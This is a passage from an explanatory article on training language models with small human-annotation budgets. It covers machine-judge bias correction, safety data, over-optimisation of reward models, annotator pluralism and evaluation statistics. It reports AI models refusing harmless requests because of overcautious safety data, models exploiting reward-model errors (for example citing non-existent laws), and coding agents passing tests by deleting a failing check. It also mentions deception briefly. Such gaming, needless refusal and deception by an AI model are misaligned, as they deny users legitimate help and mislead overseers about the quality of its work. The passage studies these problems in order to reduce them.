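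corrected loss = machine-label loss on all N machine-labelled pairs − average of (machine-label loss − human-label loss) on the n human-labelled pairs

It also reweights the human-labelled pairs if their responses came from a different model. On sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this correction gave better results than simply mixing the labels.

The same idea works for estimating a single percentage. Suppose a judge picks the shorter answer in 40% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge picks the shorter answer 42% of the time and people do so 60% of the time. Adding the 18-point difference to the judge's 40% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

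The correction removes the bias but may not save many human labels. If the judge and the people disagreed on 44 of the 200 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. This makes it about as precise as an estimate from 250 human labels. Choosing the best weight for the judge's labels would raise that number to about 320, but labelling millions more pairs by machine would not raise it further.

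Frankel and colleagues prove that training has the same kind of limit. As long as the correction removes all the bias, part of the remaining error shrinks only with more human labels, unless machine and human labels are perfectly correlated. Their own method accepts some bias to get below this limit. In the simplest case, with unlimited machine labels, the best weight on the human-label gradient is

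a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of their variance that machine labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. A team with few human labels should therefore lean more on a slightly biased judge, and rely on it less as its own labels accumulate.

A team still needs some human labels. Dong and colleagues show that without a meaningful share of true labels, their estimate doesn't converge to the correct value, however much machine-labeled data the team adds.

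### Who paid for the judge

The label counts for all these methods include only the labels a team buys itself. Judge models such as GPT-4o were usually aligned using human judgments that their developers bought. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose reward model scored two of the three datasets in the confidence-weighting study, draws on more than 40 public sources of preference pairs. Its annotators also had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before they decided. The probe depends least on labels from elsewhere, because it can read preferences from a model that has had only pretraining. However, the models in its main experiments first went through SFT on the machine-generated Alpaca data.

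There is a convincing argument that this doesn't matter to a small team that wants a generally helpful chatbot in English. The developer has already paid to build the judge, and a machine label costs a cent or two regardless of that expense. Annotation budgets don't include the cost of pretraining either. The same argument applies to reasoning traces copied from a stronger model, and to the label-free Qwen pairs, which use model size in place of a judge.

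The case for machine labels is weaker for a team whose needs differ from those of the people who trained the judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues list known biases of machine judges, which favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Showing each pair in both orders deals with the last bias, but the other two pass into the trained model. A result such as "6% of the human labels" counts only the labels a team still needs after others have trained a competent judge, and a team working in Amharic may have no such judge.

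Licences can also limit what a team does with machine labels. Some commercial providers place restrictions on training competing models with their models' outputs, and public datasets have their own terms. The Skywork team used only sources whose licences permitted their use. A team should read these terms before it labels 50,000 pairs, because it can't easily remove the labels' influence from a finished model.

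Shared errors are the hardest problem to notice when the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the finished model, as in several of the active-selection experiments. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling with GPT-4o and evaluating with Claude, which they instructed to favour concise answers because judges from different companies can share a bias towards longer ones. A few hundred human comparisons held out of training are a safer test, and they may be the best use of the annotation budget for a team that gets its training labels from a machine.

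## Where small budgets fail

Careful selection and machine labels stretch a small annotation budget, but they don't solve every problem of a small dataset. The remaining problems have different causes, and buying more labels fixes only some of them.

### Rare requests

Some tenants write to the charity because a landlord has changed the locks while they were out. Suppose this happens in 1 request in 1,000, and the model has to tell the tenant to get help that day. If the charity draws n training prompts at random, the chance that none of them is about changed locks is

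(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of such requests. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 37%. The charity would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of one example, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of ten. If there are 20 situations this rare, a random thousand will miss seven of them on average.

Collecting more labels is an expensive way to fix this. The charity's caseworkers could instead list the rare situations in an afternoon and write a few examples of each. LIMA included 13 refusals as examples of this kind, but the model still complied with four of ten malicious requests.

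In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for gaps in safety data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one theme, such as biological weapons or copyright. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. The method repeatedly adds the prompt that activates the most new safety-related features per word. It divides by length because long prompts activate more features without necessarily covering more risks. The resulting 1,200 prompts covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had marked as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random 1,200.

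In a separate test on a related dataset, models trained on prompts selected this way gave unsafe responses 8.9% of the time on average, compared with 13.1% for models trained on random prompts. Training on a set chosen to cover as few features as possible gave 13.2%, almost the same as random choice, so coverage may not explain the whole gain.

### Safety examples and needless refusals

A few hundred safety examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000.

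With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training set, the model was also needlessly cautious in response to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Standard benchmark scores hardly changed, so a team relying on them would have missed the problem.

The wording of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

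Later studies found the same trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that extra safety examples improved safety less and less while increasing needless refusals. It recommends a small set that balances types of harm and types of response. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) made models much safer with only 100 toxic prompts, but needless refusals grew as training went on, so when training stops can matter as well as the number of examples. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on a small safety set also often made models less useful on other tasks.

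*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links needless refusals to harmless cues in the harmful training prompts. If every training prompt that contains the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse a question about killing weeds. The natural remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers. Li and colleagues tested this on an instruction-tuned Llama model with no safety training. The table shows their results, averaged over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones.

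| Safety training data | Examples | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected harmful prompts | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful prompts, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, complete | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, both kinds | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

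Using eight times as many harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge barely changed the rate of unsafe responses or needless refusals. Replacing half of the selected harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, which doesn't require a larger budget, halved the needless refusals but added about two unsafe responses per hundred. Li and colleagues had a language model write the look-alikes, and a professional reviewer accepted 91% of the 200 they checked. The harmless test prompts all look suspicious, so people with ordinary questions would see fewer refusals than the table shows.

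Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, reported a similar problem with a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. When they trained it on 1,539 refusals, 145 helpful answers to harmless requests and 200 general examples, it refused half of the harmless test prompts. With 1,700 general examples, it refused 23.5%. They then raised the number of helpful answers to 280, with extra weight on cases such as helping a friend in crisis, and the rate fell to 11.8%.

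The same team had tried DPO three times without success. In one attempt, they paired refusals with the model's own harmful answers. After training, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The refusals had become more probable, but evidently not probable enough for the model to write them. SFT on written refusals worked. For a behaviour the model almost never shows, changing the method can help more than adding comparisons.

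Bad safety data can also do harm. When *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics, a small number from the Aegis dataset made attacks on the model much less successful. Adding more examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, made the model less safe, probably because many were noisy. Fine-tuning on a few examples can also undo alignment learned from a small dataset, so a team should repeat its safety tests after any later fine-tuning.

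### Training against a flawed reward model

RLHF searches for responses that a reward model scores highly, but some of these score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If the charity's annotators happened to prefer answers that cite a law, a reward model trained on 1,000 of their comparisons may score any citation highly. The language model may then learn to cite laws that don't exist. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls.

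Part of the effect comes from selecting on a noisy score. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent, bell-shaped error, then

expected true gain = gain in score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true reward and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. If the error has three times the variance, only a quarter is. Under this simple model, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly.

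Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it eventually falls. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The team then used the smaller models to train or select responses, and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

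gain = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL

Here KL measures the distance from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5.

More comparisons gave higher true scores and less exploitation of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't help. The team cautioned that larger reward models might need fewer comparisons in a different setup.

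Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL distance that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response in the dataset is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors. The table assumes that p is 0.01.

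| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL distance at which labels become the limit | Equivalent N in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.4 | about 30 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | about 270 |
| 50,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | about 2,700 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the highest possible gain by about 70%. A team with 500 comparisons would therefore do better to optimise lightly than to count on a few hundred more to make heavy training safe.

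Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with simulated labels, training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

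The experiment is limited as evidence about small budgets because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. A real team would spread 600 comparisons over hundreds of prompts and would probably get a better reward model. The theory assumes that the team picks its pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from active selection. However, reward models in one earlier test still needed about 40,000 selected pairs.

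Collecting labels in rounds is another possible remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts, again using a reward model in place of people. After one round, heavy training drove the true score below zero. After four, the score stayed positive at the same distance from the original model, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 labels, so fresh labels helped without a larger training set. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best, but some over-optimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

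Restarting each round from the SFT model was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it seldom recovered if it had been over-optimised early. They didn't test collecting 4,000 labels at once, so the study can't show how much collecting them in rounds saves on a fixed budget.

Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have found the same rise and fall with DPO. A team can save several versions during training, have people compare them, and keep the best one even if a later version has a higher reward score.

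### Whose preferences the labels record

Suppose 80% of the charity's users prefer a short answer with a link to the law. The other 20%, mostly recent immigrants, prefer an answer that explains each step. If five randomly chosen users judge each pair and the majority decides, the label will favour the short answer 94% of the time. A model that learns from these labels will give almost everyone the short answer.

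More labels from the same pool would make this worse. With 101 judges per pair, the short answer would almost always win, and the dataset would not show the other preference. With very few annotators, a group may be missing from the pool. Five people hired at random would include nobody from the 20% group about a third of the time.

This kind of disagreement is not annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) advises teams to choose annotators who reflect the people a model will serve, and to collect ratings and written examples as well as comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a diverse pool of annotators doesn't help if the team then reduces several acceptable answers to one preferred answer. The charity could avoid this by recording each annotator's group and training the model to ask which kind of answer a user wants.

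A more technical remedy is to predict each annotator's judgments separately, but *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such methods did better for people whose opinions were popular. More labels from a person were not significantly associated with better predictions for that person. This result is correlational, so it doesn't prove that extra labels are useless, but it gives a team little reason to expect that a few more will be enough.

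Hiring more people from a group may not be enough either. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, the models were worst at matching the judgments of the largest group in the annotator pool, which had 169 people. The paper suggests that the bias may come from pretraining. If so, a more diverse pool would not correct it unless developers also changed how they train or adapt the models.

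Annotators can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that reflected different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but the models nearly always write a secular one. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

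Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. Preference training on these responses could then teach a model either traditional or secular values, depending on the labels, whereas training on independent responses from 21 models had largely failed to do so. For a small team, this prompt change is probably the cheapest improvement, since it needs no extra labels.

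Better allocation of labels can also help. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combines machine labels with human ones and sends more of the human labels to groups where the machine makes more errors. In simulations, this gave more precise estimates for a minority group than spreading the labels evenly did, and the advantage was largest at small budgets. Spreading them evenly remained slightly better for the majority. The method estimates what each group thinks and doesn't train a model, but a team that relies on a machine judge could divide its checks the same way, because such judges seem to do worst for people with minority tastes.

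### What a small evaluation can detect

A team also needs labels to find out whether training worked. If 300 people each compare one pair of responses and about half prefer the new model, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 5.7 percentage points

Suppose the new model's true win rate is 55%. A test with 300 comparisons would find a statistically significant improvement only about 41% of the time. Raising this probability, called the test's power, to the usual target of 80% would take about 780 comparisons, or about 2,200 if the true win rate were 53%.

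Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model passes 30 safety tests out of 30, its true failure rate could still be 9.5%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 30. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Menezes and colleagues adjusted their mix of examples using tests too small to show which of several mixes was best. These tests had 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The chosen model refused 15 of the 16 harmful ones, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 72% to 99%. When the team compared different shares of general data, safety scores of 93.8% and 87.5% differed by a single prompt. A later test with 218 harmful prompts narrowed the range for the chosen model to 94.1% to 98.7%. On 184 harmless prompts, the model refused 9.2%, with a range of 5.8% to 14.3%.

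Someone also has to read the responses, because automatic scoring can be wrong. An automatic rule counted six of the 218 responses as failures to refuse, but a manual check found only one that complied. In a separate test, the machine judge refused to score two of six safety prompts, regardless of the model's answers. The team found the same problem in eight earlier evaluation files, which had reported averages over four prompts as if they covered six.

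A team with 5,000 labels could plan its final evaluation like this:

| Question | Human judgments | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Do users prefer the new model? | 1,000 | win rate within 3.1 points |
| Does a group with 20% of users prefer it? | 300 more from that group, in addition to about 200 above | win rate within 4.4 points |
| Does it comply with harmful requests? | 300 | a rate below 1%, if there are no failures |
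| Does it refuse harmless requests? | 300 | a rate near 10%, within 3.4 points |

This comes to 1,900 judgments, or 38% of the budget. A minimal version with 500 comparisons and 150 prompts of each safety type would take 16%. It would measure the win rate to within 4.4 points and could rule out a harmful compliance rate above about 2%. Both plans cover one finished model, so a team that tests after every round has to collect new judgments for each set of responses.

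*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n items once each ranked systems more consistently than rating n/2 items twice each. A second rating reduces the noise in an item's score, but halving the number of items makes the result depend more on which items the team happened to choose. It is therefore better to collect one judgment on each of 1,000 prompts than two on each of 500. Testing both models on the same prompts also helps, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

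Totals can hide important differences. Menezes and colleagues' model and a rival each refused 17 of the 184 harmless prompts, with no overlap. Telling which model suits a particular service requires reading the prompts each one refused.

Measuring subjective quality more precisely usually requires more labels. When answers can be checked, as in arithmetic or code, automatic tests can do most of the grading, which leaves the annotation budget for questions that need human judgment.

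### Long tasks and agents

Most small-budget studies test single answers to single prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, many RLHF methods simplify the general reinforcement learning problem by treating prompts as independent, so that each response earns its own reward. An agent that searches files, writes code and sends messages takes many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next one. Its training should maximise the total

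r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If people label only the finished run, the label doesn't show which step made it succeed or fail.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time, will complete only 37% of 100-step tasks without one. At 0.1% it will complete 90%, but confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 steps in a row without a serious mistake. Long runs are also slow to judge. In 250 hours, annotators could make 5,000 three-minute comparisons of chat answers. If comparing two long runs takes an hour, they could make only 250 comparisons in that time, with a margin of error of about six points on a win rate.

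The results on safety data and reward models in this section give little direct evidence about such tasks. Li and colleagues tested standalone prompts, and Aouad and colleagues used only the first turn of conversations. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to get worse with long-running agents but didn't measure it. The studies also didn't measure deception. Reuters reported in September 2026 that deception was among the alignment shortfalls that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

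Better selection can direct annotators to the steps where an agent is most likely to go wrong, but building the reward differently may help more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written reward and uses preferences to correct its errors. In the blood glucose monitoring task, for example, the hand-written reward penalised the best treatment because of its cost. After two updates, the method clearly outperformed every alternative on all the simulated control tasks except traffic control, where it matched one of them.

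A team training a coding agent could start similarly, with automatic tests as the reward. It could then use its labels on runs that pass the tests in unwanted ways, such as by deleting a check that would have failed. The control experiments don't show how many labels a language model agent would need for this.
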